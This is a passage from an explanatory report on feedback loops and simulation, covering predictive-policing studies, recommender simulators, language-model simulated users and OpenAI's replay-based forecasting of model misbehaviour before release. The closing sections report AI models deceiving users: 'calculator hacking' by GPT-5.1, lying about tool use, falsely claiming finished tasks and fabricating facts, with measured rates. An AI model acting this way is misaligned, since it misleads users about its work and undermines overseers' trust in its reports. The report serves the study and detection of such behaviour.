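λ is the predicted rate at time t, μ is the cell's usual rate, and the sum runs over the cell's past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The formula uses only recorded crimes, so if officers record more crime in a cell because they spend more time there, the forecast for that cell goes up.

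Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the consequences in 2016 with police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran the published algorithm on those records and compared its targets with estimates of drug use from a national health survey (Isaac, 2018, *Human in the Loop*). Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm repeatedly selected a few areas where police had already made many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the American Mathematical Society notes that white residents' estimated drug use was slightly higher.

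After that first test, which was a replay, Lum and Isaac simulated feedback by adding a 20 per cent chance that police would discover extra crime in each targeted cell. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the cells it had already picked. Critics questioned whether survey estimates based on where people live can show where drug crimes take place. In its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where both researchers had worked, replied that the loop would appear even if those estimates were wrong. This is correct, but the strength of the loop depends on the 20 per cent figure, which the researchers chose.

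Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the effect with a simple urn model. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the only officer goes. The drawn ball goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. In the long run, the officer goes only to B. Fewer visits to A produce fewer records from A, so the data don't correct the imbalance and B's small advantage keeps growing.

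Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. A fair split would send 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first area, but it ended up with all of them. When crimes reported by residents were given equal weight, the first area's share was still too high but much closer to fair, at about 60 per cent by their formula. Residents keep reporting crimes in places that police do not visit, which largely prevents the feedback loop from sending every patrol to one area.

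They also proposed that the program discard incidents discovered by officers in proportion to how often police go to each area. If police go to one area 90 per cent of the time, the program would discard 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other area. In a simulated year, forecasts from the PredPol algorithm fluctuated around the correct split with this change, but varied wildly from run to run without it.

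The field evidence comes from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions, which took part at different times between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map from either an algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random. Each map marked 20 boxes, 500 feet by 500 feet, and officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had chosen them. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on days when officers used the algorithm's map with arrests on days when they used the analyst's.

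The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the analysts, either across the divisions or inside the marked boxes. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but more crime also took place there. Arrests per 100 crimes were similar in two divisions, but in the third they were 8.5 with the algorithm and 14.9 with the analyst.

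It would be easy to conclude that the simulations were wrong. But the two sides differ on almost every point that affects the loop:

| | Oakland simulations | Los Angeles trial |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes forecast | Drug crimes | Burglary, car theft, theft from cars |
| Main source of records | Police activity | Reports from victims |
| Main outcome | Where police go | Whom police arrest |
| Comparison | Estimated true pattern of crime | Analysts' maps |

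The difference in records may matter most. Ensign and colleagues' model predicts only mild distortion when much of the data comes from the public, so an uneventful trial with burglary reports roughly fits the model. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over, and that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, or crimes that police have more discretion over. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which people reported more thefts when the police force was larger, so even victims' reports may not be fully independent of policing.

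The trial's design would also have hidden a slow feedback loop. If patrols on algorithm days had gradually filled the records with incidents from one neighbourhood, those records would have been available to both the algorithm and the analyst the next day. After six months both maps might have favoured that neighbourhood, and comparing algorithm days with analyst days would have shown nothing unusual. The trial lasted five to eight months in each division, which may have been long enough for a loop to develop. To detect one, the researchers would have needed to compare early months with late ones or keep the algorithm out of some divisions.

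Isaac adds that Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests for all types of crime, although the algorithm forecast only three, and that failing to find a difference does not prove there was none. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Isaac co-wrote the Oakland study and Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol in January 2012, during the trial. Independent checks have been rare because, as The Markup (2021) reports, the companies that sell these programs have not published their raw data.

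### Policies trained on simulated users

Some companies have tested their simulators by training a policy on simulated users and then trying it on real ones. The Chinese shopping site Taobao did this with its search rankings. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, used hundreds of millions of customer records to train simulated customers that imitate how people browse and buy. A ranking policy trained only on these simulated customers did better in live A/B tests than policies trained in the ordinary way on past records. The team also penalised the policy for actions far outside the range in the records, because a policy can otherwise learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

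In *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomasi and colleagues (2023) at Spotify built a simulator that predicts how a listener will respond to each track in a playlist. They trained a policy in the simulator and tested it on real listeners. They also compared simulated scores with live results for several policies and found a strong correlation. This is better evidence for the simulator than the success of a single policy, which could succeed despite a poor user model.

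Both tests concern immediate responses, such as whether a shopper buys something from a page of results or a listener finishes a song. Companies have plenty of data on such responses, and a simulator can learn to predict them without any model of how tastes change. A simulator could therefore pass both tests with a transition model that is wrong or missing. In the chocolate-and-kale example, it would correctly predict that chocolate does better in the first week, but it could be wrong about later weeks.

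### Simulated accounts on YouTube

Researchers outside YouTube cannot run its recommender themselves, but they can send automated accounts to the real site. If an account always clicks on the next recommendation, researchers can see where the recommendations lead. Real people make their own choices, so this does not show how much of their viewing the recommender causes.

In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave bots the viewing histories of real users. One bot then watched what the real user went on to watch, while others with the same history followed the recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan content than the real users had chosen. The gap was largest for people who watched the most partisan content. A simulation that assumed the recommender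 caused all of that viewing would have been badly wrong for these users.

Like Facebook's WW, this method runs on the real platform. Its automated accounts can show what YouTube offers someone with a given history, but because they have no tastes that could change, they can't show whether a year of those offers would change what that person wants to watch.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues tested whether video recommendations change people's opinions. Nearly 9,000 participants used a site the team had built, which had real YouTube videos and recommendations the researchers could slant. The recommendations influenced what people watched but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes. This counts against simulations in which a handful of recommendations noticeably shift a user's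 opinions. It is weaker evidence against a slow effect, since a change too small to detect after one session could still add up over hundreds.

### Measuring slow effects directly

The most reliable evidence on slow effects comes from long experiments with real users. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people learn to ignore adverts on Google's search pages. They showed two groups of users different adverts for a long period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any difference in clicking that remained had to come from what users had learned. Comparing the groups earlier would have mixed two effects, because users who see more adverts have more to click on but may also have learned to click less.

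Researchers at Google found that, over several months, people gradually clicked less after seeing poor adverts and more after seeing good ones. They used results from many such experiments to build a model that predicts the long-run change from early measurements, such as the quality of the adverts. Google used the findings when it halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages. Like a simulation, the model forecasts long-run effects, but its rate of change comes from observed users. It works only for changes similar to those the company has already tried.

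*Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm et al., 2018) reports that when YouTube made its recommendations more varied, the benefit grew over time as users got used to them, so a short trial would have underestimated it.

Companies often detect long-run feedback effects with a holdback group, a small share of users who stay on the old policy when everyone else moves to the new one. If the two groups increasingly differ over the following months, the new policy is the likely cause, as in an A/B test. The holdback group has to be fairly large because detecting small differences takes many users.

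A holdback group has other drawbacks. Its members miss any improvements, and engineers have to keep the old system working. Some people also switch devices and end up in the wrong group, a problem Lee and Hosanagar mention even for their two-week trial. If both policies learn from everyone's records, the new policy also influences the holdback group, which makes the measured difference too small. The company can prevent this by training each policy only on its own group's records, but a small group may not supply enough data.

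In a staged release, a company gives the new policy to, say, 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then half, and stops if something goes wrong. This limits the harm from faults that appear quickly. It is less suited to feedback loops, because they get stronger as more users receive the policy.

The early stages of a release can show no sign of instability, even when a full release would be unstable. In the earlier example of a recommender that forecasts minutes of clips, suppose that ε is 1.2, so a full release makes the forecast grow without limit, and that the recommender retrains on the average of all viewers. If it serves only a share s of them, that average is 10 + sεθ, and retraining is stable as long as sε is below 1, which here means that s is below about 83 per cent. At half of all viewers, sε is 0.6 and the forecast settles at 25 minutes. An analyst who compared the two halves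 would see a large effect, 40 minutes a day against 10, but retraining would look stable until the last stage.

Both methods also detect an effect only after people have experienced it, however much data is collected. With a holdback group, nearly everyone has experienced it by then. The company can bring back the old policy, but viewers who have lost the habit of watching documentaries may not regain it, and the records from those months remain in the training data.

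### A risk score that doctors act on

For some systems, even a holdback group is hard to justify. Scotland's health service has used a score called SPARRA since 2006 to predict each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next 12 months. Family doctors can see their patients' scores and are meant to act on the high ones. As in the hospital simulations, the more admissions they prevent, the less accurate the score looks in later records.

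*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth version, trained on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Doctors had access to the third version throughout those years, so the new model learned how likely patients were to need emergency care when their doctors could already see a score and respond to it. Once the new version replaces the old one, doctors will see different scores and may help different patients.

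On the recorded data, the new version ranked patients slightly better than the old one, scoring 0.799 against 0.781 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. Among the 50,000 people each version rated most at risk, about 4,000 more in the new version's group later had an emergency admission or died. Some of this advantage may be an artefact, because if doctors prevented admissions among patients the old score had flagged, those patients count as the old score's errors.

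Liley and colleagues also tested whether accuracy would last. They trained a model on data up to May 2014 and applied it, unchanged, at five later dates up to May 2017. Its accuracy did not decline significantly. This is reassuring about drift from outside causes, such as an ageing population, but it cannot rule out drift caused by using the new model, because the test replayed past data and no doctor had acted on that model's scores.

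To measure how much the score changes what happens to patients, the health service would have to withhold it from some practices, and their high-risk patients might then miss out on care. Introducing the new version region by region, in random order, would be easier to defend because every region would eventually get it. The regions still waiting would provide a comparison, but only until the last one joined.

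## Are language models better stand-ins for users?

In the simulators described so far, a simulated user is mostly a list of numbers that a formula turns into clicks. Since about 2023, researchers have also built simulated users by having a language model play the person. These users can read a plot summary, complain about a late parcel or ask a chatbot a follow-up question, which a formula for clicks can't do. But forecasting long-run effects also requires a transition model, and language models have changed that part less. In two prominent systems from 2026, the researchers still wrote by hand the main rules for how users change, much as they would have in RecSim.

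### Profile, memory and action

These simulated users usually have a profile describing the person and a memory of what has happened to them. A prompt or fine-tuning makes the language model act as that person, and at each step the model picks from a list of allowed actions.

An early example is Agent4Rec (2023), in which 1,000 simulated users look through film recommendations page by page. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, object that its users see only text, whereas people on a film site also react to posters. Their own system, the A/B Agent, shows its users a copy of a film site with pictures. It works as follows:

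1. The profile contains the age, gender, occupation and location of a real person in the MovieLens 1M ratings, along with a summary of their tastes that a language model wrote from their past ratings.
2. When a page appears, the program retrieves similar films from that person's history, comparing both descriptions and posters.
3. The language model chooses an action. On the home page it can open a film, turn the page or leave, and on a film's own page it can watch, rate or go back.
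4. The program records the action in a short-term memory and adds to the user's fatigue. Once fatigue reaches its limit, the session ends.

The fatigue rule is an ordinary formula:

F = C × (φ_max − (i − i_min)(φ_max − φ_min)/(i_max − i_min))

C is the basic number of units an action uses, i is the user's interest in the page, and the two values of φ (phi) set the range. If C is 2 and φ runs from 0.5 to 1.5, an action uses 3 units on the dullest page and 1 unit on the most interesting. In one of the paper's examples, a user who prefers adventure films from the 1980s and 1990s reaches *Lawrence of Arabia* with 25.4 of 30 units used, and leaves. Fatigue resets every session, so it can't represent someone who tires of a service over several months.

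To validate the system, Zhang and colleagues ran five recommenders on it and compared the results with what they call real-world performance. The table shows four of them:

| Recommender | Clicks, GPT-4o as user | Clicks, GPT-4o-mini | Clicks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recall on old ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 9% | 29% | 0.007 |
| Most popular | 31% | 19% | 45% | 0.022 |
| FM | 36% | 26% | 50% | 0.035 |
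| DeepFM | 45% | 29% | 54% | 0.043 |

All three language models put the recommenders in the same order, but their click rates differ by up to a factor of three. A company could use them to choose a recommender but not to predict how many clicks it would get. The "real-world" column is also weaker evidence than its name suggests, because it is a form of replay. It reports recall, the share of a person's later films that appear in the recommender's top 20, calculated from old ratings. The test shows that the simulation can reproduce a ranking that replay already provides with much less computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are cut off from outside influences such as friends and social media, and that language models may invent things or repeat themselves.

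*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), built for the same purpose, has a fuller transition model. Three numbers between 0 and 1 represent a user's mental energy, emotional satisfaction and sense that the content suits who they are. After each item, satisfaction moves 35 per cent of the way towards a target that depends on the item, so a user at 0.5 with a target of 0.9 moves to 0.64. The sense of fit follows the same rule, while mental energy rises with an item's appeal and falls with the tiredness it causes. A small trained program makes most of the choices, and a language model takes over when that program is unsure.

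This resembles the chocolate-and-kale model, except that satisfaction there moved 1 per cent of the distance to its target each week. Here it moves 35 per cent with each item, so if two users start with different levels of satisfaction and then have the same experiences, only about 1 per cent of the difference remains after ten items. A slow loss of satisfaction would have to come from the user's memory, which helps to set the targets. Zhang and colleagues chose the formulas themselves and say the three numbers do not measure anyone's actual psychology.

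Unlike the A/B Agent, PsyBer-Agent has been compared with real people. The researchers gave 500 people and 500 simulated users the same interface and the same fixed recommender. The click rate was 30.0 per cent for the people and 29.6 per cent for the simulated users. The simulated users' rate fell to 27.8 per cent when they had no memory, and to 25.0 per cent when they had neither memory nor profiles. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results do not show that the system can predict satisfaction or rank rival recommenders as a live A/B test would. In a separate replay of recorded film choices, PsyBer-Agent matched the real person's decision 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 19.3 per cent for Agent4Rec.

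### Four kinds of agreement

A simulator can thus get the average almost exactly right and still be wrong about most individual decisions. It helps to separate four things that a simulated population might get right: a single person's response, the average response, the differences between groups, and change over time. In this invented example, half of the viewers are young and half are old, and the figures give the share who click on a documentary:

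| | Young viewers | Old viewers | Everyone | Everyone, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80% | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Simulated | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The simulation matches today's average exactly, but if its clicks are otherwise random, a simulated viewer does the same as their real counterpart only 52 per cent of the time. It also fails to reproduce the decline or the difference between young and old viewers. The last column matters most for forecasting feedback effects, but most of the evidence on language-model users concerns single responses and averages.

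### Customers who are too easy to serve

The most detailed comparison of averages comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers instead had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators that faced the same agent.

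They summarised the results in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare how often people and simulated users do certain things. If people do something at rate H and the simulator at rate M, the score is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

For example, 15.3 per cent of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that customers give afterwards. In the table, the "people" column shows how closely separate groups of people agreed. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the best simulator.

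| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Amount of information given | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Doubt and requests for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions when things go wrong | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings given afterwards | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The index weights every score equally, which may not suit a particular use. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 loses the most points on style, but the ratings matter more for forecasting whether customers will come back.

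Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and they rarely blamed the agent when it failed. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people but up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Simulated customers also gave overly favourable ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversation as far more human-like than people did and reported more willingness to use it again, although it judged task completion slightly more strictly.

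Unlike real customers, *τ*-bench customers also cannot give up on what they came for. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with records of real purchases and found that the distortion was concentrated among people who did not buy. This is a serious weakness for long-run forecasts, because the people who leave a service are often the ones a developer most needs to know about.

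Better instructions may not be enough to fix these faults. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks, some behaviour became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A more direct approach is to measure each fault separately. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the share of task information that comes from the user, u, in simulated and real conversations:

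ρ = [u_sim/(1 − u_sim)] / [u_real/(1 − u_real)]

If real users supply half the information and simulated users supply three quarters, ρ (rho) is 3, and the agent's task is easier than it would be with real users.

The human customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were people paid to act out written instructions. They had no money of their own at stake, so real customers may be angrier still. The study also covers only single conversations, so it can't show whether a customer who was treated badly would return the following month.

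### Models trained on what users wrote

Companies train chatbots to be helpful and polite, which makes them odd choices for playing an impatient customer. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM, on what users themselves wrote. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Naous's team swapped the roles in 384,000 existing conversations so that the model learned to produce the human's side.

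The agent in Zhou and colleagues' study did worse with UserLM and the three other specialised models they tested than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to these models' trouble in following complicated instructions. A simulated customer that forgets which flight to change is hard to serve, but for a different reason than real customers are, so the low success rates don't show that the specialised models are more realistic. UserLM scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below most of the ordinary chatbots in the main comparison, and it sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

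Training simulated users on real users' data looks more useful in open-ended conversation, where there are fewer instructions to follow. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a role-playing chatbot as its user and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the second assistant won 57 per cent of comparisons with the first. Using a larger user model produced a better assistant only when the user model was fine-tuned.

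But the messages came from people using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The Lucas critique applies here too, since people may ask for different things, and put up with less, once assistants improve. Suh and colleagues prepared a second user model from later conversations to test for this.

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to simulate people, using written criticism of its attempts. It outscored GPT-5.4 on six of ten benchmarks. The benchmarks consist of questions and single conversations, so they do not test whether a simulated user changes over time as a person would.

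### Digital twins of individual people

A "digital twin" is a simulated user that represents one particular person. In September 2026, Science News reported that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent (Gupta, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*). Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. They then gave 1,784 of these people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article.

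The accuracy score gives partial credit for close answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation instead measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
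| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving language-model "twins" hundreds of a person's answers improved their accuracy by only 0.002 over giving them a few demographic facts. The extra answers helped more in telling people apart, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

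Averages were not much better: the twins' average answer differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from surveying ten random people. A company could reduce that survey's error by asking more people, but adding more twins wouldn't help, because they all err in the same direction.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) obtained much better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose current version uses the newer Claude Opus 5.5. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also collected survey answers. Simulations given both kinds of information matched the person's exact answer on 72.8 per cent of questions from a large social survey. Simulations given only demographic facts matched 60.4 per cent, hardly better than always picking the most common answer.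 Participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time two weeks later, so the simulations with both kinds of information came fairly close to the practical limit.

The newer model may explain part of the difference between the studies, but the tests also differed. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from interviews and other survey answers, after removing questions that overlapped. Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten. Peng and colleagues included many situations unlike anything in the twins' records. When Park and colleagues predicted choices in games with real money, the extra information did not help, and the simulations were no more accurate than using the average choice as the prediction. Forecasts about recommenders depend on what people do, so the result for games is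 more relevant than the one for opinions.

Both studies also compared accuracy across groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. With richer information, Park and colleagues reduced the accuracy gap between political groups from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, no larger than the gap in how consistently the people themselves answered. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. A simulator with uneven accuracy could miss a harmful effect on one group even if it predicts the overall effect well.

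Some apparent successes may come from memorization. People often stick with whatever option is already selected (the default effect). Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published experiment but not in a new one, probably because the language model had learned the published result. The same problem could affect tests on MovieLens or Amazon data, which have been public for years. If a model correctly predicts a viewer's rating of *The Shawshank Redemption*, the prediction may partly reflect the film's general reputation rather than that viewer's taste.

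### Do simulated users change as people do?

The closest comparison over several months uses data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 2.12 million interactions from 200 users over three months, including activity on videos, live streams, adverts and shopping. They gave language models part of a user's history and asked them to predict what the user did next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100, while human annotators scored 56.1 on a sample of the tasks. Giving the models up to eight times as much history did not reliably improve their predictions.

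Chen and colleagues also measured how much interests changed from one day to the next, using 1 minus the Jaccard index of the topics on consecutive days. This is 0 if the topics stay the same and 1 if none recur. Real users averaged 0.63. Simulated people in LoCoMo, an existing set of artificial long-term conversations, averaged 0.17.

This is weak evidence that simulated people are too constant. The two groups were not matched, and chatting produces different topics from scrolling through videos. Daily turnover is also different from lasting change. Someone who alternates daily between football and cooking videos scores 1 every day, even if their tastes stay the same for years.

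There is stronger evidence that simulated users vary too little. Chen and colleagues compared how much behaviour varied within one user's history with how much it varied between users. The ratio was about 0.29 for real people and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated users, who were therefore hard to tell apart. A simulation may understate homogenisation if its users are nearly alike from the start, because the recommender has little variety to remove. The models also overestimated how often users would like, share or buy, and had difficulty reproducing angry complaints.

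The study used replay, and Chen and colleagues leave closed-loop tests to future work. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes that most research on simulated people does not check whether their behaviour becomes less faithful over long interactions. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) cites evidence that language models have great difficulty reproducing continuous sequences of behaviour.

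Smaller studies give some idea of what might go wrong. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes a test in which models used interviews with 54 people to predict their answers in new situations. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49 per cent of the time about whether a person's attitude would change. When it did predict a change, it got the direction right 89 per cent of the time. The first result is a problem for developers, who usually want to know whether a new policy will change people at all.

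The opposite error occurs when a simulated user changes for the wrong reason. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that two simulated users with identical profiles can end up representing different people under different test conditions. Suppose a profile describes only a 40-year-old nurse. If the test offers her documentaries, the language model may assume she loves history, and if the test offers clips, it may assume she has less free time. A difference in her later viewing would then look like induced drift, even though the policy had not changed her.

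The researchers detected this by asking about traits the test could not have altered, such as those fixed before it began. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the simulated people were not the same in both. Adding the relevant traits to the profile reduces the problem, but the researcher has to know which traits are relevant. A hand-written simulator avoids the problem because it can start both runs with the same numbers.

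### One model on both sides

When developers use models from the same family for both the simulated user and the system under test, the two may share habits of expression and mistaken assumptions. If both take "next Friday" to mean the same day, developers won't learn from the simulation that half of real customers mean a different one. Over many rounds of retraining, the two models could get better at communicating with each other while the system gets worse at understanding people.

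It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their GPT-5.2 agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ranking of simulators stayed largely the same, so their main result was probably not due to the agent and simulator coming from the same model family. But assistants that Suh and colleagues trained with role-playing users did much worse when tested with a user model based on real messages. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing with several different simulators and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, because simulators from different companies can still share a fault such as excessive politeness.

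### Where language models help

The best argument for simulating users with language models is that some systems cannot be tested without them. A simulated user with hand-written rules can choose among ten videos, but it can't reply to a chatbot that has misunderstood a question about a refund, because researchers would have to anticipate everything the chatbot might say and write a response to each possibility. A language model can also switch to a new subject with little extra work, as the A/B Agent did when it moved from films to fashion.

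These benefits require more computing. PsyBer-Agent took two weeks and 52 billion tokens (pieces of text) to run five million simulation tasks, even though a small program made many of the decisions. The chocolate-and-kale model can simulate a year of viewing with a few lines of arithmetic.

Scholars disagree about how far to trust such simulations. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed agent-based models that use language models as actors and found that many studies judged the results only by whether the behaviour seemed believable. They argued that language models may make such simulations harder to validate. A researcher can read the rule that makes a household move in Schelling's model, but not a language model's reasons for choosing an action. Anthis and colleagues (2025) defend the method as promising. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports that they consider it especially promising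 for pilot studies and for generating hypotheses.

These positions are compatible if simulations are used to find problems for people to check. Simulated customers are too patient and polite, so if one still gives up on a chatbot, the chatbot probably has a real fault. If none gives up, the developer learns much less, because simulated customers rarely give up anyway.

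## How well does replaying real conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

A chatbot developer can test a new model on the millions of real messages people have already written to its earlier models, instead of inventing users. To forecast how a new model will behave, OpenAI has the unreleased model write the next reply in real conversations with the current model, then counts how often that reply is bad. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this deployment simulation, but it is a form of replay, since the recorded users cannot respond to the new model. The researchers compared their forecasts with the model's behaviour after release.

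### From recorded conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers have not seen before.
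4. Another language model grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of replies it marks as bad is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader marks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues studied four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of the models' use. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task.

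Suppose someone asked the old model for help with a tax form and complained that its answer was wrong. In the replay, the new model writes only the reply to that complaint. The complaint stays in the conversation even if the new model would have answered correctly in the first place, and nobody responds to the new model's reply. The method therefore leaves out how this person would continue the conversation, what they would ask for after a month with the new model, and how their conversations would affect a later model trained on them.

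In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. That is plausible if most misbehaviour depends on the most recent request. The result is weak evidence about slow effects, because the forecasts covered only the second and third weeks after release. Simulating more turns may still become important for realism, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

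### Predicting the direction of change

The researchers compared deployment simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The second assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as in the previous model.

Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the six cases the challenging prompts missed involved extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change. Excluding extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7, a modest advantage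 in a small sample.

A developer does not know beforehand which rates will change that much, so a more useful measure is how often a forecast of a large change comes true. In the published figures for the same kinds of content, the simulated rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them, but by 1.5-fold or more in only 7. A forecast of a large change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a poor estimate of the change's size.

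The method can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have caught this behaviour before the real release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the period, so this success rests on a single case. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

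### Predicting the rate

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of a behaviour and a release. The typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. However, a high correlation is easy to achieve, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

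The team also ran a more formal test on GPT-5.4. It publicly registered its forecasts in March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of bad replies. If the forecast rate is p and the real rate is q, the penalty per reply is:

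−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest when p equals q. By this measure, deployment simulation did better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, which is no evidence of an advantage). The table shows five of the behaviours, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
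|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

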